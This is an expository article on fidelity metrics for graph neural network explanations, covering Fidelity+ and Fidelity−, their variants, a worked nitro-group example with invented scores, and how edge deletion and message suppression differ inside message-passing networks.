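# Fidelity metrics for graph neural network explanations and the out-of-distribution problem of masked graphs

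## Molecules as graphs and explanations as subgraphs

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, as input. Chemists use GNNs to predict properties of molecules, such as whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria, and GNNs also work on social networks and citation records. A GNN outputs a prediction without an explanation, so researchers have built methods called explainers. An explainer takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions and picks out the part of the graph that accounts for the prediction, such as a few bonds of a molecule.

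Researchers often use fidelity metrics to judge an explainer's choice of bonds. They delete either the chosen bonds or all the others and measure how much the network's output changes. But a molecule missing half its bonds is out of distribution, meaning that the process behind the training data would almost never produce it. The output may therefore change because the input is unusual, regardless of what the deleted bonds contributed.

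### From atoms and bonds to a class probability

In a molecular graph, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. Each atom has a list of numbers called its features. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) used atom features including the element, the atomic number, whether the atom belongs to an aromatic system and how many hydrogens it holds. They also marked each bond as single, double, triple or aromatic. Work on explanations often uses fewer features. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) uses only the element, encoded as a "one-hot" row of zeros with a single 1 in that element's slot.

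A molecular graph can represent hydrogen atoms as nodes or as a count stored on the heavier atom. For the small molecules that Gilmer and colleagues studied, including hydrogens as nodes produced graphs of up to 29 nodes and made training roughly ten times slower. The choice also affects which bonds an explainer can select. An amino group (NH₂) on a carbon ring has three selectable bonds if its hydrogens are nodes, but only one if they are stored as a count.

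Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight earlier models follow one scheme, which they named message passing. Every node holds a vector, its state, which starts out as its features. In each layer, every node gathers messages from its neighbours, combines them, and computes a new state from the result and its old one. In the notation of Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, and with a sum as the way of combining, one layer reads:

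$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} c_{uv}\,\psi\big(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the state of atom $v$ after $l$ layers, and $N(v)$ is the set of atoms that send it messages. The function $\psi$ computes the message from $u$ to $v$, which is weighted by $c_{uv}$, and $\phi$ computes the new state from the old state and the weighted sum of messages. The parameters of both functions are learned in training. After three layers, an atom's state reflects everything up to three bonds away. Because a bond carries messages both ways, the software stores it as two directed edges, or arcs. Some explainers score the two arcs separately.

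The network still has to give one answer for the whole molecule. A readout function pools the final states of all atoms into a single vector, most simply by adding them up:

$$h_G = \sum_{v} h_v^{(L)}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Averaging and taking the maximum are common alternatives, as Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*. A classifier then turns $h_G$ into one raw score per class, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

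$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

These networks can be tiny. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes one with three layers that classifies every test graph correctly. Every node starts with the value 1. The first two layers give each node a state of 20 numbers, and the last gives it a state of two, one for each class. The network sums each of these two numbers over all nodes and applies softmax to get the class probabilities.

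### Three ways to weight a message

Much of the difference between GNNs is in the weight $c_{uv}$. A nitro group (NO₂) attached to a carbon ring is a convenient example because its nitrogen has three neighbours: two oxygens and one ring carbon.

The graph isomorphism network, or GIN, sets every neighbour's weight to 1. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) designed it this way in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* because a sum preserves counts. Three identical neighbours have the same average and maximum as one such neighbour, but a different sum. A GIN layer adds the neighbours' states to the node's own state, multiplied by $1+\epsilon$ for some fixed or learned number $\epsilon$, and passes the total through a small ordinary neural network. The nitrogen therefore receives the states of both oxygens and the carbon, each with a weight of 1.

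The graph convolutional network, or GCN, of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, scales each message by the degrees of the two atoms involved:

$$c_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}}$$

The degree $\tilde d$ is the number of bonds an atom has, plus one, because each atom in a GCN also sends a message to itself. The nitrogen has $\tilde d = 4$, each oxygen has 2, and the ring carbon, with two ring neighbours besides the nitrogen, has 4. Each oxygen's message to the nitrogen gets the weight $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$, and the carbon's gets $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$. The oxygens' messages get more weight only because the oxygens have fewer bonds, not because of their chemistry.

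A graph attention network, or GAT, computes the weights from the atoms' states. In the version that Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Graph Attention Networks*, a small learned function assigns a score $e_{uv}$ to each pair of neighbours, and a softmax over all the senders to $v$, including $v$ itself, turns the scores into weights:

$$c_{uv} = \frac{e^{\,e_{uv}}}{\sum_{k \in N(v)} e^{\,e_{kv}}}$$

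The nitrogen's four incoming weights add up to 1, and training determines the size of each. Later experiments often use GATv2, a revision of GAT that keeps the softmax. In both GCN and GAT, the weight on one bond depends on which other bonds are present, so deleting a bond can change the weights on others.

### Explanations as masks

For fidelity metrics, an explanation is a set of edges $S$ said to account for the prediction on a graph $G$. The remaining edges form the complement, $G \setminus S$. Some methods also select atoms or features, but explanations usually consist of edges.

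A mask represents an explanation as one number $m_e$ for every edge $e$. A hard mask assigns 1 to edges in $S$ and 0 to deleted edges. A soft mask keeps all the edges and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. Soft masks are popular because gradient descent can adjust them smoothly, which it cannot do with a yes-or-no choice. However, the training molecules contain no bonds with a weight of, for example, 0.4. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that a value strictly between 0 and 1 may itself add meaning or noise to the input.

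Most soft masks are eventually converted to hard ones. In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) learned a soft mask and then dropped the low values. They set the size of the explanation to 10 for real datasets and to the size of the known answer for synthetic ones. The experimenter chooses these sizes, and a different cut-off gives a different $S$ from the same mask.

Sparsity measures how much an explanation leaves out:

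$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|S|}{|E|}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph. An explanation that consists of three bonds in a molecule of thirty has a sparsity of 0.9. The measure is needed because the whole graph is always a perfectly faithful explanation of its own prediction, and a useless one. It also has to be held fixed in comparisons. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) points out that smaller structures tend to matter less to the prediction, so an explainer that selects more edges can score higher for that reason alone. Its experiments therefore compare methods at similar sparsity.

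To measure sparsity, *MotifExplainer* (2022) counts edges, while methods that select atoms count atoms. Soft masks don't strictly leave anything out, so *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for GNN explainers, uses the entropy of the normalized mask. Lower entropy means a sparser explanation, because the mask concentrates on a few elements.

A handful of explainers recur in the experiments on fidelity:

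- GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, learns a new soft mask for each prediction.
- PGExplainer, from Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains one auxiliary network that then produces edge masks for any number of graphs.
- SubgraphX, the method of *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, searches among connected subgraphs and returns a group of atoms with all the bonds between them.
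- Gradient methods score an edge, atom or feature by how steeply the class score changes as that input changes.

### Test graphs with a known motif

To test whether explainers work, researchers want graphs where they already know which part matters, and the easiest way to get them is to build them. Luo and colleagues made BA-2Motifs by growing random graphs with the Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many edges, and then attaching one of two small patterns, or motifs, to each graph. Half the graphs get a "house", a square with a triangular roof, and the other half get a ring of five nodes. The motif determines the class. The usual version has 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes each, and all nodes have identical features, so the classes differ only in graph structure. An explanation consisting of exactly the six edges of the house has a sparsity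 of about 0.76. BA-Shapes, an earlier dataset by Ying and colleagues, attaches 80 houses to one large graph, and the network's task is to classify individual nodes.

MUTAG is the standard test on real molecules, with labels that record whether a compound is mutagenic in a species of *Salmonella*. Chemists have long associated carbon rings carrying NO₂ or NH₂ groups with mutagenicity, so the nitro group serves as the motif. However, papers use the name MUTAG for different datasets. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both describe a set of 4,337 molecules, averaging about 30 atoms each by the latter's figures. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* uses the name for a set of 188 molecules of about 18 atoms each, and calls a separate dataset Mutagenicity. Di Mauro and colleagues also list the two separately. Two scores reported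 on MUTAG may therefore come from datasets with no molecules in common, which can be told apart by their number of molecules.

The Benzene dataset contains real molecules, as MUTAG does, but its labeling rule is known with certainty, as in the synthetic graphs. Each molecule is labeled by whether it contains a benzene ring, a hexagon of six carbon atoms, and the ring's bonds serve as the reference explanation.

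Ying and colleagues scored the explainer by treating the motif's edges as the right answers and checking whether it ranked them above the rest. Luo and colleagues summarized the same comparison as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the network used, and plausible if it matches what people expect. If an explainer highlights the nitro group of a mutagenic molecule, a chemist will find the explanation plausible, but the network may have used something else, such as the size of the molecule or an atom that happens to be common among the mutagens in the dataset. In that case, a faithful explanation will look wrong to the chemist even though it reveals a fault in the network that the plausible one hides.

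Agreement with a motif measures plausibility. It also measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the motif, which can't be determined from the dataset alone. Yuan and colleagues accept planted motifs as reasonable approximations of the true explanation. Rathee and colleagues are more cautious because there is no guarantee that the trained network used the planted subgraph. On BA-2Motifs, plausibility and faithfulness can differ even when accuracy is perfect. With only two classes, a network could learn to detect houses and predict "ring" whenever it detects none. The five edges of the ring would then contribute nothing that the network detects, and an explainer that correctly ignored them would score lower on agreement with the motif.

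For real molecules, researchers disagree about the correct explanation. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success that GNNExplainer highlighted the carbon ring along with the NO₂ and NH₂ groups. A year later, Luo and colleagues observed that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules. They treated only NO₂ and NH₂ as motifs and criticized GNNExplainer for highlighting the ring. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper that proposes a rival method, again counted the ring as important and criticized PGExplainer for picking out separate edges. *MotifExplainer* treats MUTAG as having no ground truth, which seems the safest reading. Non-mutagenic molecules have no agreed motif, and Luo and colleagues left them out of their scoring.

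Rathee and colleagues found a partial way around this. They took nodes that a network had misclassified, added decoy edges linking them to training nodes with the correct label, and retrained the network. When the prediction then changed to the correct class, the decoys had very probably caused the change, so a good explanation should contain them. This comes closer to a known correct explanation than a planted motif does, but it applies to a network that the experimenters have deliberately altered. For the network someone actually wants to explain, there is no record of which edges mattered, so much of the field tests explanations by changing the graph and observing how the network's output changes, which requires no reference answer.

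## Fidelity+ and Fidelity−: definitions, variants and a worked example

Researchers who explain image classifiers often cover part of a picture and check whether the network still recognizes it. In 2019, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues applied this test to graphs in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each explainer they compared gave every node a saliency value between 0 and 1. The researchers occluded all nodes with a value above 0.01 and defined fidelity as the resulting drop in the network's classification accuracy.

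Because this test only removes the explanation and doesn't evaluate it alone, the survey by Yuan and colleagues uses two scores. Fidelity+ follows the 2019 idea and deletes the explanation $S$. Fidelity− deletes the complement and keeps only $S$. Two years later, Amara, Ying and colleagues built a general evaluation framework around the pair in *GraphFramEx* (2022), partly because they thought the field relied too much on synthetic datasets.

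### The formulas

Let $p_c(G)$ be the probability that the network gives to class $c$ on the full graph. $G \setminus S$ is the graph without the explanation's edges, and $G_S$ is the graph with only those edges. Over $N$ graphs, the probability forms are:

$$\text{Fidelity}^{+}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[p_{c_i}(G_i) - p_{c_i}(G_i \setminus S_i)\Big]$$

$$\text{Fidelity}^{-}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[p_{c_i}(G_i) - p_{c_i}(G_{S_i})\Big]$$

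Fidelity+ tests whether $S$ is necessary for the prediction. Higher values are better, because changing or removing $S$ should degrade the prediction. Fidelity− tests whether $S$ is sufficient, and lower values are better, because the prediction should hold when $S$ is kept and its complement is changed or removed.

The accuracy forms replace each probability with a 1 or a 0. Let $\hat y(G)$ be the class that the network predicts for $G$, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if not:

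$$\text{Fidelity}^{+}_{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y(G_i)=c_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y(G_i \setminus S_i)=c_i]\Big)$$

$$\text{Fidelity}^{-}_{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y(G_i)=c_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y(G_{S_i})=c_i]\Big)$$

Yuan and colleagues note that the probability form is more sensitive than the accuracy form. The accuracy form captures a change only if it alters the predicted class.

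### A worked molecule

The molecule in this example, and all its scores, are invented. A carbon ring carries one nitro group, and a network gives the molecule a probability of 0.90 for the class "mutagenic". The explanation $S$ consists of the nitro group's three bonds, two from nitrogen to oxygen and one from nitrogen to the ring. Without these bonds the network's score falls to 0.30. With only these bonds it is 0.55. So:

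$$\text{Fidelity}^{+}_{\text{prob}} = 0.90 - 0.30 = 0.60 \qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-}_{\text{prob}} = 0.90 - 0.55 = 0.35$$

The nitro bonds clearly affect the output, but they aren't enough on their own to preserve the prediction. The network may also use the ring, or the prediction may change because a molecule with only three bonds left is unlike the molecules it was trained on.

For the accuracy forms, suppose that the network predicts "mutagenic" whenever the score is above 0.5. The full molecule passes (0.90), the molecule without its nitro bonds fails (0.30), and the nitro bonds alone pass (0.55):

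$$\text{Fidelity}^{+}_{\text{acc}} = 1 - 0 = 1 \qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-}_{\text{acc}} = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Both accuracy values are perfect, although the probability forms indicate a middling explanation. The accuracy forms can also change sharply when a probability near the threshold shifts slightly. If the nitro bonds alone had scored 0.49, Fidelity− would have risen from 0 to 1 in the accuracy form, but only from 0.35 to 0.41 in the probability form. Averaging over many graphs smooths out these jumps but doesn't recover the size of the probability changes.

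### The true label or the network's own prediction

The reference class $c_i$ can be the true label or the class that the network predicted. Yuan and colleagues describe it as the original prediction, but then the first indicator in their accuracy formula is always 1, because it compares the prediction with itself. The indicator can vary only if $c_i$ is the true label. Amara and colleagues say that an explanation concerns the "phenomenon", such as what makes molecules mutagenic, when $c_i$ is the true label, and the "model" when it is the predicted label.

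The choice makes no difference when the network is right. If a laboratory test has found the invented molecule harmless, so that the network is wrong, the numbers look like this:

| Reference class | Full molecule | Without S | Only S | Fidelity+ (prob.) | Fidelity− (prob.) | Fidelity+ (acc.) | Fidelity− (acc.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic (predicted) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
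| Non-mutagenic (true) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.60 | −0.35 | −1 | 0 |

The network and the explanation are the same in both rows. But when the true label is the reference, deleting the nitro bonds moves the prediction towards the right answer, so Fidelity+ becomes negative. This penalises an explainer for correctly finding the cause of a mistake. The predicted class is therefore the better reference for judging faithfulness. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), which presents an explainer that scores the paths messages take through the network, uses the predicted class in its Fidelity−.

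PyTorch Geometric, a common GNN library, returns only accuracy forms from its function *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*. For phenomenon explanations, the function takes the absolute value of each graph's change in correctness, which turns the −1 in the table into 1. For model explanations, it returns the share of graphs whose predicted class changes. With two classes, these rules always give the same number, because any changed prediction goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With three or more classes, a prediction can also change from one wrong class to another, and only the model rule counts that change.

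The absolute value also stops gains and losses from cancelling. If, out of 100 predictions, deleting the explanations makes ten correct ones wrong and ten wrong ones correct, the signed score is 0 and the unsigned score is 0.20. Pope and colleagues' original measure, a difference between two accuracies, is signed.

*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses different names for the model versions. Its "probability of necessity" is the percentage of graphs whose prediction changes when the explanation is removed, which is accuracy-form Fidelity+. Its "probability of sufficiency" is the percentage of graphs for which the explanation alone gives the original prediction, which is 1 minus accuracy-form Fidelity−.

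### Combining the two scores

An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. In Yuan and colleagues' results on BA-2Motifs, a dataset of synthetic graphs with a house or a ring attached, PGExplainer had a Fidelity− of 0.02 at a sparsity of 0.7, the best of all the methods compared. But its Fidelity+ was only 0.11, while randomly chosen edges reached 0.49. The edges it picked were enough for the prediction, yet deleting them had little effect on it. One possible reason is that the remaining edges also supported the prediction, as a second nitro group might in a molecule.

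The simplest way to get a single number is to subtract. For one graph:

$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} - \text{Fidelity}^{-} = \big[p_c(G) - p_c(G\setminus S)\big] - \big[p_c(G) - p_c(G_S)\big] = p_c(G_S) - p_c(G \setminus S)$$

For the invented molecule, this difference is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, which is the same as 0.55 − 0.30. The intact molecule's score cancels out, so the difference depends only on the network's outputs for masked graphs.

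Amara and colleagues proposed the characterization score instead. It is a weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−, so that higher is better for both parts:

$$C = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fidelity}^{+}} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\text{Fidelity}^{-}}}$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ set how much necessity and sufficiency count. With equal weights, the version that *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives, the invented molecule gets:

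$$C = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times (1-0.35)}{0.60 + (1-0.35)} = \frac{0.78}{1.25} \approx 0.62$$

The accuracy forms, with a Fidelity+ of 1 and a Fidelity− of 0, would give exactly 1.

The characterization score is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of its inputs, so a perfect Fidelity− can't make up for a very low Fidelity+. It can when Fidelity− is simply subtracted from Fidelity+, so the two measures can rank methods differently. On Yuan and colleagues' averages for BA-2Motifs, the difference is 0.09 for PGExplainer and −0.05 for random edges, which puts PGExplainer ahead. The characterization score computed from the same averages puts random edges ahead, with 0.47 against 0.20 for PGExplainer.

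The characterization score also needs inputs between 0 and 1, and signed probability scores can fall outside that range. On a dataset of tweets converted to graphs, Yuan and colleagues found a Fidelity− of −0.11 for SubgraphX, meaning that keeping only the explanation raised the probability of the class on average. If lower is better, −0.11 ranks above 0, even though the prediction has moved further. Using absolute values would reverse this ranking.

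### Unfaithfulness

Fidelity− follows one class. The unfaithfulness score compares the network's entire output on $G$ with its entire output on $G_S$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k} \qquad\qquad U = 1 - e^{-D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q)}$$

$P$ holds the class probabilities on the full graph and $Q$ those on the explanation alone. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The exponential squeezes it into a scale from 0, for no change, towards 1. In the invented molecule $P$ is (0.90, 0.10) and $Q$ is (0.55, 0.45):

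$$D_{\text{KL}} = 0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.55} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.45} \approx 0.443 - 0.150 = 0.293 \qquad\qquad U = 1 - e^{-0.293} \approx 0.25$$

Lower values are better for both unfaithfulness and Fidelity−, but unfaithfulness increases when the prediction changes in either direction. If the nitro bonds alone scored 0.99, Fidelity− would be −0.09, which looks better than the 0 for an unchanged prediction, while unfaithfulness would be about 0.13.

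Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, describe unfaithfulness as a smoother version of Fidelity− and report that the two behaved similarly in their experiments. They tested networks designed to output an explanation with each prediction. One of these, ProtGNN, had an unfaithfulness of 0.00 on MUTAG but a Fidelity− of 0.10. Some molecules changed class even though the probabilities hardly moved, which can happen when many predictions lie close to the decision threshold.

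Definitions of unfaithfulness differ in what they remove. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) takes the score from the benchmark in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022). It describes the score as keeping the original values of only the top-ranked features. Christiansen and colleagues also delete the irrelevant nodes and edges.

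### The whole graph wins

Suppose an explainer returns every bond in the molecule. Then $G_S$ is the same as $G$, so Fidelity− is $p_c(G) - p_c(G) = 0$ and unfaithfulness is $1 - e^0 = 0$. Both scores are perfect for any network. For Fidelity+, removing $S$ leaves only unconnected atoms. If the network no longer classifies them as mutagenic, the accuracy-form Fidelity+ and the characterization score are both 1, the highest possible value, even though the explanation is useless. If the network classifies unconnected atoms as mutagenic by default, Fidelity+ is 0.

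In the first experiments, on a dataset of molecules tested for activation of the estrogen receptor, Pope and colleagues' gradient method had a fidelity of 0.53, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal features by their gradients. But the gradient method's sparsity was only 0.21 percent, meaning that it had flagged almost every atom in the molecule for one class or the other. Its maps for the two classes were also nearly identical, so the fidelity test probably blanked out almost every atom. Pope and colleagues reported the low sparsity and recommended Grad-CAM instead because it distinguishes between classes.

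In less extreme cases, Gui and colleagues observe that larger explanations tend to do better on both scores, with a higher Fidelity+ and a lower Fidelity−. Yuan and colleagues advise selecting the same percentage of the graph for every method.

Any single percentage is still arbitrary, so many papers plot fidelity against sparsity. The explainer ranks all the edges, and the experimenter computes fidelity with the top 10 percent as $S$, then the top 20 percent, and so on. The curve shows whether one method does better at every size or only at some. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* presents SubgraphX's results this way. Some explainers can't match a chosen size exactly because they select whole groups of atoms, so *MotifExplainer* compares methods at similar levels of sparsity.

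*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* (2022) points out that equal sparsity doesn't make different graphs comparable. At a sparsity of 0.9, an explanation can contain six bonds in a 60-bond molecule but only one in a 12-bond molecule, which is too few for a nitro group. Selecting a fixed number of bonds avoids this problem, but ten bonds would be most of the smaller molecule and only a sixth of the larger one.

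Another approach includes the explanation's size in the score. *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (2025) multiplies average fidelity by average sparsity, so an explanation consisting of the whole graph scores 0 because its sparsity is 0. However, doubling sparsity raises the score as much as doubling fidelity, and nothing about the network justifies weighting the two equally.

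### Random explanations of the same size

Even at a fixed size, a fidelity score means little without a baseline. In Yuan and colleagues' test on BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's Fidelity+ of 0.497 was barely above the 0.490 for random edges, while SubgraphX's 0.864 was clearly better. Most explainers beat random selection, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the metrics are correct. This result shows that the scores depend on which edges an explainer picks and not only on how many, but it doesn't show that they measure how much those edges matter to the model's prediction.

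Christiansen and colleagues replaced each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size and recomputed all the scores. ProtGNN's perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00 on MUTAG was not evidence of faithful explanations, because random subgraphs also scored 0.00. On their version of BA-2Motifs, PIGNN+P classified every graph correctly, but its explanations had a Fidelity+ of 0.01, compared with 0.50 for random subgraphs. The random subgraphs also had a Fidelity− of 0.50, with no variation between runs. Since the two classes are equally common, this pattern would be expected if the network put every masked graph in the same class.

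### Conflicting names, signs and directions

"Fidelity" can have opposite meanings in different papers. The table shows how some of the works above use the term and its variants.

| Source | Name | Operation on the graph | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Fidelity+ | Delete S | Higher |
| Yuan and colleagues | Fidelity− | Keep only S | Lower |
| *Subgraph Explorations* | Fidelity | Delete S | Higher |
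| *MotifExplainer* | Fidelity | Keep only S | Lower |
| *An Experimental Survey* | Inverse Fidelity | Keep only S | Accuracy close to the original |
| *A Survey on Explainability* | Fidelity | Keep only S | Predictions close to the original |
| Dai and colleagues | Fidelity+ | Empty the input, then add the top-ranked features back | Faster rise |
| Dai and colleagues | Fidelity− | Delete edges in order of importance | Faster fall |

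Dai and colleagues use plus and minus to mean adding and deleting, so their Fidelity− is closest to what Yuan and colleagues call Fidelity+. They nevertheless cite Yuan and colleagues for Fidelity−.

Some papers also contain mistakes about these metrics. An appendix by Zhang and colleagues describes Fidelity+ as the effect of removing important parts but then swaps the two formulas, so that Fidelity+ is computed on the explanation alone. The characterization score directly below keeps its usual form, so putting the swapped values into it gives 0.37 for the invented molecule instead of 0.62. Christiansen and colleagues define a low Fidelity− as a sign of sufficiency, but when their networks do better on Fidelity− than on Fidelity+, they conclude that the explanations are necessary rather than sufficient, the reverse of what their definition implies. Because usage is so inconsistent, readers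 can interpret a fidelity score safely only by checking which edges the experimenters deleted, which class they followed and whether they took absolute values.

### Current practice

Papers from 2026 still use the plain metrics, though some include more warnings than others. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network and a matching explainer, and compares the explainer with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and others on five datasets. It reports probability-form Fidelity+ and Fidelity− at matched sparsity, using only test graphs that the network classifies correctly, so there is no need to choose between true and predicted labels. Citing *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023), Feng, Yang and colleagues warn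 that the changes to the graph may shift its distribution and so affect the scores. They therefore treat fidelity as a way to compare explainers under one shared procedure. This limit is sensible, but the comparison is fair only if the procedure distorts every explainer's score equally.

Zhang and colleagues give no such warning. They criticize fidelity on other grounds, arguing that an explanation can match the network's behavior without reflecting what causes a molecule's property. They then train networks to focus on known motifs and use faithfulness scores to check that the training worked. Because the scores are close to the maximum on two molecular datasets, they conclude that the networks rely mainly on the motifs. Their paper is about distribution shift between training and test molecules, such as when the test molecules are heavier. They don't extend this concern to the masked molecules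 used to compute the faithfulness scores.

*Measuring What Matters* (July 2026), a benchmark covering eight explainers, ten tasks and about two million explanations, calls its faithfulness measure "Pertinence". It found that several popular methods give stable explanations with very poor pertinence.

An explainer can also use the same deletion test to choose its explanation. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) divides a graph into groups of nodes, deletes each group and each link between groups separately, and keeps those whose deletion lowers the output by more than the average effect of deleting a single edge. This computes Fidelity+ for one piece at a time, using the logit of the true class instead of its probability. Some changes are easier to see in the logit. In a two-class network, a fall in probability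 from 0.999 to 0.97 looks negligible but halves the gap between the two logits. An explainer that uses deletion may have an advantage when it is also scored by deletion, because any distortion that deletion causes can affect both the explanation and its score.

In their experiments, Feng and colleagues keep all nodes and edges, shuffle the features of the masked nodes within the graph, and average the network's output over ten shuffles. On BA-2Motifs, where all nodes have identical features, shuffling would leave the input unchanged, so every explanation would get a Fidelity+ of 0.

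## What removing an edge does inside the network

The formulas for Fidelity+ and Fidelity− use the network's output on a graph without certain edges, but they don't specify how to remove those edges. Suppose a node averages three incoming messages, 3, 6 and 9, to get 6, and we then remove the edges that carry the 6 and the 9. If the software deletes both edges and recomputes the average, the node gets 3. If it keeps the edges and sets their messages to zero, the node still divides by three and gets (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1.

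Di Mauro and colleagues studied the difference between structural deletion and message suppression. Structural deletion removes an edge from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the edge set, such as degrees and attention weights. Message suppression keeps the edge and all the weights, and sets only the edge's message to zero. In the intact average, the message of 3 contributes 1 to the total of 6, and suppressing the other messages leaves that contribution unchanged. If their edges are deleted instead, the node computes its average as if it had only one neighbour, which triples the weight of the remaining message.

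### One name for several operations

PyTorch Geometric's fidelity function runs the network with the edge mask for Fidelity− and with one minus the mask for Fidelity+. The library suppresses messages by multiplying each one by its mask value in every layer, after computing the message and before combining it with the others, as the source code of its message-passing module shows. With a soft mask, no message disappears completely. For example, a bond with a mask value of 0.4 sends 40 percent of its message in the Fidelity− test and 60 percent in the Fidelity+ test.

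The library also has functions that return the explanation or the complement as a separate graph. Debian's packaged copy of *explanation.py* shows that these functions delete edges from the edge list. They count every edge with a mask value above zero as part of the explanation, so if a soft mask is positive everywhere, the explanation is the whole graph unless the user applies a cut-off first. Two researchers with the same library, network and mask can therefore report different fidelity scores.

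Deleting bonds leaves the atoms in place. If an experimenter keeps only the three bonds of a nitro group in a molecule of 30 atoms, those bonds join four atoms, and the other 26 remain but are isolated. A readout that sums over atoms still sums 30 terms, or only four if the experimenter deletes the isolated atoms too.

SubgraphX removes atoms in two ways. While it searches for candidate explanations, it deletes an atom with all its bonds and, if the molecule splits, keeps only the largest piece. To score a candidate, it sets the features of atoms outside the candidate to zero but keeps the molecule's structure, because, according to *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. An atom with zeroed features can still pass messages between its neighbours from the second layer on.

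*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) estimates how much each atom contributes to a GNN's output by fitting a simpler model that approximates the GNN. It compared deleting atoms with replacing their features by average values. On 15 small molecules from Mutagenicity, its estimates for single atoms were close to the exact values either way. For interactions between atoms, the cosine similarity to the exact values (1 is a perfect match) was 0.991 with replaced features and 0.886 with deletion, even though the deletion runs used a larger approximating model. The paper's explanation is that deleting atoms changes the routes messages take, which makes the network's output less smooth.

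Each bond is also stored as two arcs, one in each direction. Removing only the arc from an oxygen to the nitrogen stops the oxygen's message, but the oxygen still receives the nitrogen's. Counting arcs instead of bonds can also spread the same percentage over more of the molecule. In a molecule with 30 bonds, the top 10 percent is three bonds or six arcs, and the six arcs can lie on six different bonds. Each of those bonds then carries messages in only one direction, which never happens in the training molecules. *CF-GNNExplainer* (2021), which explains a prediction by finding edges whose deletion would change it, removes both directions of an undirected edge together.

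Finally, an edge can matter in one layer and not in another. PyTorch Geometric applies the same mask to every layer, but Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, chose edges separately for each. Of the edges their method, GraphMask, kept in a question-answering network, 51.6 percent were in the first layer and 19.6 percent in the third. They also noted that deleting edges can leave some nodes with few neighbours, which may make a GNN unstable if all the nodes in its training graphs had many, and that many edges may matter only for normalization. GraphMask therefore replaces an unneeded message with a learned baseline value instead of dropping the edge. Researchers who run ablation studies on language models make a similar choice between zero and other replacement values.

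### When deletion and suppression agree

Di Mauro and colleagues proved that structural deletion and message suppression give the same output if every layer meets two conditions:

- The aggregator, the function that combines messages, *absorbs zero*: adding messages of zero never changes its result.
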